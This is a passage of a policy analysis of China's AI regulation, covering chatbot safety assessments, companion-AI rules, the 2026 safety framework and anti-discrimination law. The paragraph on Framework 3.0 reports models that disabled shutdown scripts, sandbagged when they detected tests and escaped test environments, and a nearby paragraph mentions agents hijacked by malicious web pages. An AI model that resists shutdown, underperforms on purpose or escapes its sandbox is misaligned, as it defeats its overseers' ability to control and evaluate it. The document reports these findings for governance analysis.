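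The company then filters all its data and checks the result. People examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean, and software examines at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. The company checks another sample of 4,000 items for personal information, which it may use only with consent or on another legal ground. It must also record where it got the data and may not collect from websites that forbid automated copying. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts whether the stricter data requirements are enforceable when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

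People who label training data must be trained and pass a test. No one may both label data and review labels on the same task. A reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer.

**Question banks.** Next, the company writes questions to test its model. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks: the 29 above, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Each of the 17 risks under core socialist values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870.

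A company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when its chatbot refuses to answer. One contains questions the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with inciting separatism. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Without the second bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

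The tests have the same pass marks in the 2024 and 2025 documents. The table shows what those marks allow at the minimum sample size.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | 2% of the sample |
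| Chatbot answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Chatbot answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% | 15 refused |

The assessment's 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, which partly explains why it looks lenient for a state so concerned about political speech. In the finished product, the company can add a filter that blocks many of the remaining bad answers. The assessment also calls for a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly.

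The 90% is an average across all the risks, so a model can pass while failing badly on one of them. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of these. The chatbot could give a sexist answer to every one and still pass with up to 75 other failures. The same arithmetic applies to subversion, but a regulator is unlikely to overlook a consistent failure there.

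The company also writes its own test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and its test method does not require the final questions to be new to the model. A high score may therefore partly reflect preparation for the test. The score is better evidence that the company has worked on the listed risks than that the chatbot will behave well with the public.

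A company offering a chatbot must also disclose the chatbot's limitations and the personal data it collects, and provide a way to complain. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. If someone keeps entering illegal requests, the company must take measures such as suspending the service. TC260-003 set the limit at three such requests in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies set their own limit and announce it.

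**Filing.** TC260-003 allows a company to do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company does it, at least three responsible people sign the report: its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment. One person can fill two of these roles. Failing a requirement does not automatically end the process, but the company must explain the failure and how it will correct it.

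For generative AI, filing is close to a licence in practice, although the measures do not use the word. Under the 2022 rules, a provider submits its details within 10 working days of starting the service, and the CAC has 30 working days to register a complete application. Regulators, however, expect generative AI companies to file before launch. The Hangzhou company applies through the provincial CAC office, which can put questions to the chatbot before the file goes to Beijing.

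TC260-003 required a company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model to use one already on file. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit this condition, but apps that call a filed model can generally use a shorter registration procedure with the provincial office.

After launch, the company should refresh its question banks at least once a month and report changes to its filed details within 10 working days. It must repeat the safety assessment after every "important" update to the model. The standard does not define "important", so a company that releases a new version each month has to decide for itself when to test again. If it retests less often, its original results are a poorer guide to the chatbot people are using.

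### Human-like companion services

Another set of rules would apply if the Hangzhou company gave its chatbot the personality of a devoted girlfriend. The CAC published a draft of these rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

The draft covered AI that imitates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts emotionally with people (text reprinted by the news site Huanqiu, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that this could mean only companion apps or almost every chatbot, and that the burden on companies would largely depend on which reading was chosen. The final rules are narrower, covering only AI that interacts emotionally with people on a continuing basis. They exclude customer service, general question answering, work assistants,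 education and research where no such interaction takes place.

General chatbots remain a difficult case because the rules do not specify whether they apply based on a service's design or its actual use. For example, some people confide every night in an assistant that the company designed for writing emails. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) call for clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

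The final text (Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026) prohibits companies from flattering users excessively to make them emotionally dependent, or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Companies also may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. After every two hours of continuous use, the app must remind the user of the time. When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly without trying to prolong the conversation.

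If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It therefore has to monitor very private conversations for signs of distress. The rules require companies to protect privacy when they do this but don't specify how much monitoring is acceptable. Users can copy and delete their chat histories. Companies need separate consent, or another legal basis, to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats.

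Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. To apply these limits, companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. 董 and 汪 criticise the rules' single standard for deciding who is vulnerable and propose considering mental condition, since a severely lonely or depressed adult may be at greater risk than a contented teenager.

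Providers of AI companion services must complete a safety assessment before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). App stores have to verify the assessment before listing an app. This may be a stronger incentive than the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, because an unlisted app loses most of its potential customers. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules, unlike the 2023 measures, are unlikely to cover providers based abroad.

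The Carnegie Endowment saw the draft as a significant expansion from controlling online content to addressing wider social harms. That fairly describes the new duties, such as preventing AI companions from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, but the political controls remain. The list of prohibited content includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts that challenge its version of history.

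Within weeks, ten government departments issued related trial measures on ethics reviews for AI, and the CAC published draft rules for digital humans, according to the Han Kun lawyers 段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. Under the ethics measures, some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need a review by outside experts as well as the organisation's own committee.

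### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Binding rules deal with services that already exist. For newer risks, TC260 publishes a framework that it has revised every year since 2024. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is advisory and carries no penalties.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, gives development and safety equal weight. It recommends tolerating new technology and using regulatory sandboxes, but acting promptly on threats to public interests, national security or human survival.

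Its risks fall into three groups: faults in the technology itself, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. Algorithmic bias belongs to the first group and can come from design choices or poor training data. Classifying bias this way helps engineers find its source but provides no remedy for the people harmed by it.

The largest change is that AI agents now have their own risk category and an appendix on managing them. An agent that books business trips, for example, may have access to its user's email and bank card. A malicious web page could give it false instructions, or it could misunderstand the task and buy the wrong ticket. The framework covers such planning errors, as well as excessive permissions, compromised tools and corrupted memory.

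Version 2.0 of TC260's framework already covered loss of human control, but version 3.0 describes it more concretely. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can predict or control. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

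None of this binds companies yet, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to influence regulators. In an interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. TC260's guidance can also become a national standard, as TC260-003 did within about 14 months.

### The draft standard for grading risks

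A draft standard from July 2026 could make the rules depend more on how people use AI. TC260 proposes to classify each application by its setting, its task, and the system's capability and autonomy, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). The developer or operator would then estimate how likely and how serious each risk is. The result would be one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major.

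The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade. For example, a hospital assistant that poses little danger to computer networks but could recommend a fatal dose is graded "major" overall if its physical risk is "major". This prevents a company from offsetting a serious danger with low risks elsewhere, which the 90% pass mark for chatbots allows.

An appendix lists ethical risks and risks to computer systems, information, the physical world and human thinking. Separately, TC260 has invited participants to draft security guides for finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

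China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and infers that TC260 wants an unusually long consultation. The year is more likely a misprint for 2026, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication.

The draft sets out a method for sorting applications into five levels. A "major" grade will have no legal consequences of its own until regulators attach duties to the levels.

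### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU has one AI law, which assigns duties mainly according to what a system is used for. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most requirements for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026. Under the postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they would start by December 2027, or by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Both the EU and China require labels on some AI-made content. A chatbot's political answers are central to China's safety assessment, but the EU does not test them before launch. The EU is stricter about companies that use AI internally to rank job applicants. It treats such software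 as high-risk even if the public never sees it, while in China the software falls outside the generative AI measures and would normally need no filing.

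## Fairness in official texts: equal access and protection from discrimination

China's official AI texts have condemned discrimination since 2019, usually alongside a promise of equitable access. The government supports access with plans, public money and officials who report on progress. Protection from discrimination, by contrast, depends mainly on duties that companies owe to regulators, and the person affected can enforce only some of them. Most of China's AI rules also do not cover software that a company uses only internally, so they offer little help to a woman in Shanghai who loses a job because an employer's software ranks women lower.

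| Text | Whom it protects | From what | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | Stakeholders in general, disadvantaged groups | Bias in data, design and use; regional gaps and the digital divide | Nobody |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Users, vulnerable and under-represented groups | Exclusion from AI's benefits, biased systems, misuse of official power | Nobody |
| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Anyone about whom a computer makes a decision using personal data | Unfair results, unreasonable prices or terms | Regulators, prosecutors and, in part, the individual |
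| Algorithm rules, 2022: minors | Children and teenagers who use online services | Harmful content, online addiction | Regulators, using other laws |
| Algorithm rules, 2022: older users | Older people who use online services | Fraud, services that ignore their needs | Regulators, using other laws |
| Algorithm rules, 2022: workers | People who receive work through an app | Loss of pay and rest | Regulators, using other laws |
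| Algorithm rules, 2022: prices | Consumers | Unreasonable differences in price based on their habits | Regulators, using other laws; consumers may also sue under those laws |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Groups defined by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health | Discrimination by public generative AI services | Regulators; users can complain to them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Nobody in particular | Bias as a technical fault | Nobody |

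### The ethics documents

In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The principle on fairness and justice calls for equal opportunity and for developers to eliminate bias and discrimination when they collect data, design algorithms and build products. A separate principle on inclusivity and sharing aims to narrow regional gaps, end the digital divide, help disadvantaged groups and prevent monopolies.

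The committee therefore treated access and non-discrimination as different aims from the start. But it did not list any grounds of discrimination, such as sex or ethnicity, or make anyone responsible for looking for bias.

The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 come closest to equating fairness with access. The drafters considered public concern about bias and discrimination, according to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*. The clause on fairness and justice, translated in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is mostly about sharing AI's benefits across society. Under the same clause, suppliers should also offer vulnerable groups alternatives where needed. For example, a hospital might keep a staffed desk for patients who cannot use its booking app.

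Non-discrimination appears elsewhere in the norms, in the opening statement of aims and in an article on research and development. Under that article, developers should review their data and algorithms and "strive" for systems that do not discriminate. The article does not cover a bank or an employer that buys a biased system from someone else.

The norms took effect on publication and apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The committee can explain them and guide their implementation, but the norms do not specify how to enforce them, according to the introduction to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre.

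Later documents did not continue in this direction. In May 2026, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued ethical guidelines for AI applications with nine principles. According to SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), fairness means eliminating prejudice and discrimination, while a separate principle on shared benefits calls for rejecting monopolies. This is nearly the reverse of the 2021 wording. The guidelines are only a reference document, although SESEC describes lower compliance risk as an incentive for companies to adopt them.

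Official statements for foreign audiences also mix equal access with protection from discrimination. In July 2026 the industry ministry helped launch an international action plan on AI ethics. The plan's next steps include sharing technology that corrects bias, protecting the rights of women, children, older people and disabled people, and closing the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026).

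The wording of these ethics texts is therefore weak evidence that China understands fairness only as access. The texts are better evidence that their drafters saw no need to give individuals a remedy.

### The 2022 algorithm rules

Binding rules could have supplied that remedy, but the final version of the 2022 algorithm rules protects people from discrimination less directly than the draft did. The draft barred platforms from using "discriminatory or biased user tags". User tags are labels, such as "new parent" or "bargain hunter", that platforms attach to people to decide what to show them. Regulators removed the phrase, as DigiChina noted in comparing the two versions, but kept a ban on turning unlawful or harmful keywords into tags.

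Suppose a recruitment site tags a user as a recently married woman and then shows her fewer senior jobs. The tag itself could have breached the draft, but under the final rules a regulator would probably have to rely on the general ban on algorithms that violate laws or ethics. That ban carries a fine, so some protection remains, but a case is harder to build. The user can also delete the tag if she knows about it.

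It is unclear why the regulators dropped the wording. They may have thought the Personal Information Protection Law already covered the problem, but the legislature had adopted that law on 20 August 2021, a week before the draft rules appeared. Or they may have found the phrase too broad, since much ordinary advertising sorts people by age and sex.

The rules protect four groups by name, though in different ways. Platforms may not steer minors towards online addiction or content that could harm their health. They must also consider what older people need when travelling, seeing a doctor, shopping or dealing with officials, and help protect them from online fraud. These duties to older people mainly concern access. Platforms that assign jobs through an app must protect workers' pay and rest and improve the algorithms that set working time and rewards. These are labour protections, which would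 apply even if the app treated every courier equally badly.

The clause on prices is closer to anti-discrimination law. It prohibits unreasonable differences in prices and other terms based on a consumer's preferences, buying habits and "other such characteristics". For example, a hotel site may not charge a loyal customer more because she seldom compares prices. The quoted phrase might extend to sex or ethnicity, but the clause is mainly about habits.

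The clauses on workers and prices protect people based on their role in the digital economy, and those on minors and older users protect them based on age. European and American equality laws cover a wider range of personal characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity. Under the Chinese rules, companies must run a complaints system with a published procedure and time limits. Anyone can also report a breach to the regulators, who must deal with it promptly. The rules themselves do not provide for compensation.

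### Automated decisions and the right to sue

The strongest individual protection comes from Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a law that is not specifically about AI. The article covers automated decisions, which a computer program makes about people after analysing their behaviour, finances, health or similar matters. Organisations that make such decisions must be transparent and ensure that the results are fair and impartial. They may not give people unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade.

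If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. If a company rejects such a request, the person can sue. Someone who suffers damage can seek compensation, and the company is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. When a violation affects many people, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can bring a case.

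The job applicant in Shanghai has a limited right to ask why the software rejected her, if the employer used it to make the decision. An employer can weaken her position by having a manager approve every ranking, because the decision is then no longer fully automated. Article 24 also does not list protected characteristics or set a test for unequal effects. She would have to persuade a court that a ranking that disadvantages women is not "fair and impartial", with little guidance on what that phrase requires.

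She may have a stronger claim under employment law. The Employment Promotion Law of 2007 prohibits discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, sex and religious belief, and allows victims to sue. Since 2019, Chinese courts have recognised disputes over equal employment rights as a separate category. These rules still apply when an employer uses software. The applicant's main difficulty is proof, since the employer holds the other candidates' rankings. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions on withheld data should help.

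China has no general anti-discrimination statute, however, and protection outside employment is less consistent. For example, filing usually does not cover banks' internal credit-scoring models. In June 2026 the financial regulator partly closed this gap. It told banks and insurers to avoid algorithmic discrimination when they develop and use AI, according to 宋亦桐's *金融监管总局：金融机构开发应用人工智能应避免算法歧视等不公平性问题* (2026). This guidance makes banks answerable to their supervisor, but a customer who was refused a mortgage would still need a law to sue under.

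### Bias in generative AI

The 2023 measures on generative AI list more protected characteristics than any of the other AI rules. Providers must take effective steps to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when they choose training data, design and improve a model, and run the service.

Nine of the 31 risks in China's national safety standard concern discrimination, so a company must write at least 450 test questions about them before launching a chatbot. Few other countries have a requirement this specific.

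The measures protect people mainly from what a public chatbot produces. They clearly cover a sexist joke from a chatbot. If an employer uses the same chatbot to sort job applications, the chatbot's provider still has its general duty to prevent discrimination, but the measures place no matching duty on the employer. Users can complain to the provider or report it to the authorities, but the measures do not entitle them to compensation for discriminatory output.

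Framework 3.0 treats bias as a technical fault. TC260 lists incomplete instructions for data labelers as one cause, because labelers' mistakes can amplify prejudice. The committee also warns that when one AI model generates synthetic data to train another, errors and existing biases can accumulate with each round.

Officials also link the framework to international access. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies stressed shared benefits and helping developing countries build AI capacity. Xinhua lists the academy among the bodies that helped write the framework.

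### Comparison with EU and US law

A job applicant in the EU can rely on equality law that is much older than the AI Act. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For sex and ethnic origin, the protection also covers many goods and services.

The directives cover indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, hiring software might mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers. The applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

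The EU's AI Act is meant to add checks before harm occurs. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias, and people affected by certain decisions will have a right to an explanation. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins explain in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) that the EU first drafted the Act as a product-safety law and added protections for fundamental rights under pressure from the European Parliament. This history helps explain why most of the Act's duties, like China's, fall on companies.

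The European Commission has proposed delaying these duties, and the *AI Governance Handbook* cites a 7 May 2026 notice that the Council and the Parliament had agreed to simplify the rules. For now, European applicants depend mainly on the older equality and data protection laws.

The United States has no comparable national AI law, but its civil rights statutes apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other laws cover age, disability, housing and credit. Applicants can challenge practices that have a "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statutes, so individuals can still sue, but with less help from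 the government. In 2025 a federal judge allowed job applicants to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged people over 40.

Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026), in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*, are more favourable to China than this comparison. They examined the binding duties that would apply to a rehabilitation robot, AI-assisted debt collection and the allocation of computing time. "FAIR" in their title refers to findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable data, not to fairness. For the robot, they found explicit anti-discrimination duties in China and only voluntary fairness guidelines in the United States. For debt collection, they describe China's duties as preventive and the American laws as reactive.

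Sharma and colleagues' finding is compatible with weak individual rights, because they classified what operators have to do, and a company can have a duty to prevent discrimination without owing anything to a particular victim. They acknowledge that their information on Chinese enforcement comes from secondary sources. On paper, China requires more of AI companies in advance than the United States does, American law gives an injured person more ways to sue, and the EU does some of both.

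### An example: equal access with unequal accuracy

A simplified, invented example shows how the two kinds of fairness differ. Suppose hospitals in a city and in a rural county use the same software to find a disease on scans. In the city, 90% of patients have access to the tool, and it finds 95% of the cases it examines. In the county, only 30% have access, and it finds 85%, perhaps because the developer trained it on images from the newer scanners in city hospitals.

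The number of cases found is the number of ill people multiplied by the access rate and then by the detection rate. Per 1,000 ill people, that gives:

| Situation | Access | Detection rate | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 95% | 855 |
| County at the start | 30% | 85% | 255 |
| County with equal access | 90% | 85% | 765 |
| County with equal accuracy only | 30% | 95% | 285 |

At the start, the tool finds 600 fewer cases in the county than in the city. Raising rural access to 90% closes the access gap and reduces this difference to 90 cases. The difference remains because the tool misses 135 of the 900 ill people it examines in the county, compared with 45 of 900 in the city. An official who reports only the access rate would record complete success despite these missed cases.

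The example also supports the Chinese emphasis on access. If the county improved the software first and left access at 30%, it would find only 30 more cases, while expanding access would find 510 more, even with the worse software. A regulator who kept the tool out of the county until it was equally accurate would protect rural patients from unequal treatment but leave far more of them undiagnosed.

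But accuracy becomes more important as access grows. A software improvement that finds 30 more cases at the start would find 90 more after the expansion. A government that spreads AI quickly therefore has a growing reason to measure errors separately for each group. A national average would hide differences between groups, especially if most patients in the data lived in cities.

The medical historian Zhang Daqing of Peking University argues in 张帆's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the risks of medical AI largely follow existing social inequalities. Older people benefit less from the technology and find its risks harder to recognise. They also often have no part in writing the rules or holding providers to account. For Zhang, then, wider access would not be enough if the people who gain it have no say in how the system works.

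The 90 patients may not have suffered discrimination in law. Living in the countryside is not a protected characteristic under the EU directives or the main American civil rights statutes. China's generative AI measures prohibit discrimination by region, but they would not normally cover a scan-reading tool inside a hospital. If the errors were linked to patients' ethnic origin instead, those in the EU could rely on a racial equality directive that covers healthcare.

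### The case for putting access first

Chinese defenders of this priority present access as both a right and a route to growth. 丁义浩 (2026), in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理*, argues that *puhui* means protecting the right to development and equal opportunity as well as widening the coverage of AI products, so that people and firms can obtain the resources they need and share in the gains. 丁, a professor of Marxism writing in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, warns that computing power, data and skilled workers are concentrating in a few rich countries and large companies, which raises the cost of entry for small firms and developing countries. Within a country, some poor, older and disabled people are left out because they lack a connection or the skills to use one.

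The argument fits two established ideas in Chinese politics. Official human rights doctrine puts subsistence and development first, on the ground that other rights mean little to someone in poverty. "Common prosperity" (共同富裕) is the Party's goal of narrowing income and regional gaps. On this view, it is more unjust for a village to have no AI diagnosis than to have a slightly less accurate tool.

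International law supports part of this reasoning. The United Nations' 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development recognises development as a right of every person and all peoples. It describes all human rights as indivisible and calls for states to give equal attention to civil and political rights. The declaration supports treating access as a matter of justice, but offers no basis for postponing protection from discrimination until a country is rich.

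丁 does not propose such a delay. The article lists algorithmic discrimination first among AI's ethical risks and calls for effective channels for appeals and remedies. It does not specify which body would hear an appeal or what that body could order.

### Collective and individual ethics

Another explanation for the Chinese emphasis is cultural. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the 2019 principles with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the EU. They trace the Chinese principles to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and social harmony. These principles set a direction for society, and individuals benefit as members of the nation. The European guidelines, which they trace to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism, set limits that protect individuals from companies and the state.

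Fairness is one of the main examples in Fung and Etienne's comparison of European and Chinese AI principles. The European group named characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and disability, whereas the Chinese committee wrote about upgrading industries, reducing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies. The contrast is real, but Fung and Etienne take the Chinese points from the committee's principle on inclusion, and the neighbouring principle on fairness is about bias.

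They also emphasise a difference in tone. They write that in Europe AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese committee wanted discrimination eliminated "as much as possible". The latter phrase appears in the English version of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on China Daily's website. DigiChina's translation does not include this qualification, so an argument about two civilisations should not depend on it.

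Confucian tradition is also an incomplete explanation. Fung and Etienne observe that Japan has a similar heritage but relatively low trust in government. A simpler explanation for the weakness of individual claims against the state in China is that the Party supervises the courts that would hear them. Culture may still influence which arguments officials find persuasive. Fung and Etienne recommend that countries adopt both approaches.

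The main objection to a collective approach is that it may leave individuals without a claim of their own. Once the county in the example reaches 90% access, it has met its target, so a patient whose disease the tool missed cannot complain that the county fell short of it. An enforceable right would establish who owed the patient a duty and which court or regulator could order a remedy. Without one, the patient has to rely on officials to decide that unequal accuracy deserves their attention.

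Defenders of China's approach can reply that individual rights also leave many people unprotected. Victims of algorithmic discrimination seldom know that a system treated others better, and few can afford an expert to prove it. A regulator who tests systems before launch can protect people who would never have sued. This is a good argument for China's safety assessment of chatbots, but a weaker defense of its approach to hiring and credit, where systems generally need no comparable test before use.

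### Chinese scholarship on bias

Chinese scholars also discuss discrimination, even though official texts emphasize access. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics from leading Chinese journals, nearly all published in 2019 and 2020, and recorded the problems each one discussed. Privacy had the most entries, with 99, while equality, which included bias and discrimination, had 95.

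When the scholars discussed equality, their most common example was price discrimination by algorithm. Many also discussed the digital divide and the power of large technology companies. They often mentioned sexist, ageist or racist AI but seldom analysed it in detail. The 2022 algorithm rules are similar in that they explicitly address prices but no longer mention discriminatory tags.

Academic priorities matter because scholars help write official texts. According to Zhu, Xue Lan, a specialist in science policy, chaired the committee behind the 2019 principles. Computer scientists were also working on fairness. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveys Chinese ethics guidelines and technical projects, covering topics including fairness, privacy and safety.

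Fewer than half of the articles in Zhu's sample cited a real AI scandal, and the companies they named most often were Google, Facebook and Microsoft. American cases may have been better documented at the time, but American companies were also safer to criticise than a Chinese ministry or police force. Similarly, Zhu found that scholars discussed the intrusion of AI surveillance as a matter of privacy and very rarely used the word "freedom".

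The review is limited as evidence of current opinion because it ends before the main binding rules took effect, and its search for "AI ethics" may have missed articles that used "governance" instead. But together with the legal texts, it shows that Chinese law and scholarship both recognise bias, which rules out the strongest version of the claim about Chinese fairness. Both give more attention to prices and unequal access than to sex or ethnicity, and the law sets out more duties for companies than legal claims for individuals.

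### Ethnicity and the state's own conduct

Ethnicity is a harder case because the texts prohibit ethnic discrimination while the political rules restrict discussion of it. China's constitution declares all ethnic groups equal and forbids discrimination against any group. The 2023 measures list ethnicity first among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and the safety standard requires tests for ethnic discrimination. A chatbot that insults Tibetans or Uyghurs should therefore fail those tests.

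The constitution also prohibits acts that undermine the unity of ethnic groups, and the safety standard bars content that undermines national unity. An accurate account of discrimination in Xinjiang could count as such content, so companies have a strong incentive to block both insults and serious complaints. Rules that protect a minority from abusive language may therefore make it harder for its members to describe unequal treatment.

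The 2022 and 2023 rules do not cover some of the state's own uses of AI, such as software that a police force uses internally to select people for questioning. If that software sorted people by ethnicity, as investigators have documented for Uyghurs, the longest list of protected characteristics in China's AI rules would not apply.

The 2021 ethical norms do address officials. In AGORA's translation, they prohibit the improper use of power to infringe people's legal rights and call on those who manage AI to respect privacy, freedom and dignity. This is the clearest statement in the ethics documents that the state can be a source of harm. It complicates Fung and Etienne's view that the Chinese approach guards only against commercial abuse, although the norms have no means of enforcement.

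The Personal Information Protection Law also binds state bodies and has a separate section on them. They may handle personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. They must normally inform the people concerned, unless the law requires secrecy or notice would obstruct their work. If a state body breaks the rules, a higher authority or the data protection regulator orders it to correct the fault, and the officials responsible may face discipline. State bodies face no real equivalent of the large fines that companies can receive.

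Citizens can challenge many government decisions in administrative courts, but these courts do not review criminal investigations. Someone flagged by a secret system may also never learn that there is a decision to challenge, and would usually have to rely on one part of the state to restrain another.

European and American law also leaves gaps. Chun and colleagues note that the AI Act excludes national security and military uses. In the United States, someone who sues the government under the constitution's equal protection guarantee generally has to prove intentional discrimination, which is harder than proving unequal effects. Police forces in both places have used systems that critics consider biased. But people there can bring discrimination claims before courts that regularly rule against the government, and journalists and civil rights groups can publish the evidence. In China, legal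 remedies for people singled out by ethnicity are weakest in cases where the state has the most power over them.

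## Measured access to AI, at home and abroad

More than half of China's population now uses generative AI, nearly three times as many people as at the end of 2024. Older people and people without a college education are adopting it more slowly than everyone else. Abroad, China has promised poorer countries a larger share of the technology. The clearest sign so far that it is keeping this promise is its freely downloadable models, though companies release them for their own reasons.

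### Counting the users

The main figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a public body under the CAC, which also regulates AI. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) put the number of generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. By the end of June 2026, the number had passed 700 million and the share of the population had passed 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

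The June 2026 figure is less reliable than the earlier ones. 王 (2026) calls it an estimate in Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. The state broadcaster's summary of the new report, 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), also gives some of the same percentages as the December survey, such as the 76.0% of users who ask AI questions and the 47.8% who use it for pictures or video. CNNIC probably reused the December answers and projected the new total. The summary does not break down the 700 million by age or education, so comparisons between groups must use the December data.

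For its regular survey, CNNIC calls random landline and mobile numbers in all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland and interviews residents aged six or over. It weights the answers to match official population statistics. The margin of error for national percentages is at most 0.64 points at 95% confidence, but it is wider for smaller groups. The survey leaves out people who have no phone, which matters little because 98.8% of people own a mobile. Refusals could matter more, because people who refuse to be interviewed may also be less comfortable with technology. CNNIC doesn't give a response rate in its description of the method.

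Anyone who has used a generative AI product or service in the past six months counts as a user, even if they asked a chatbot only one question in that time. The definition treats them the same as someone who uses one all day.

### Age and education

CNNIC publishes the age breakdown of both internet users and AI users. Dividing the number of AI users in each age group by the number of internet users in that group gives a rough rate of AI use, assuming that everyone who uses AI is online.

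| Age | Share of internet users | Share of AI users | Internet users of this age who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or under | 18.1% | 26.4% | about 78% |
| 20–29 | 12.8% | 21.3% | about 89% |
| 30–39 | 18.5% | 22.0% | about 64% |
| 40–49 | 16.1% | 15.1% | about 50% |
| 50–59 | 19.0% | 10.1% | about 28% |
| 60 or over | 15.4% | 5.1% | about 18% |

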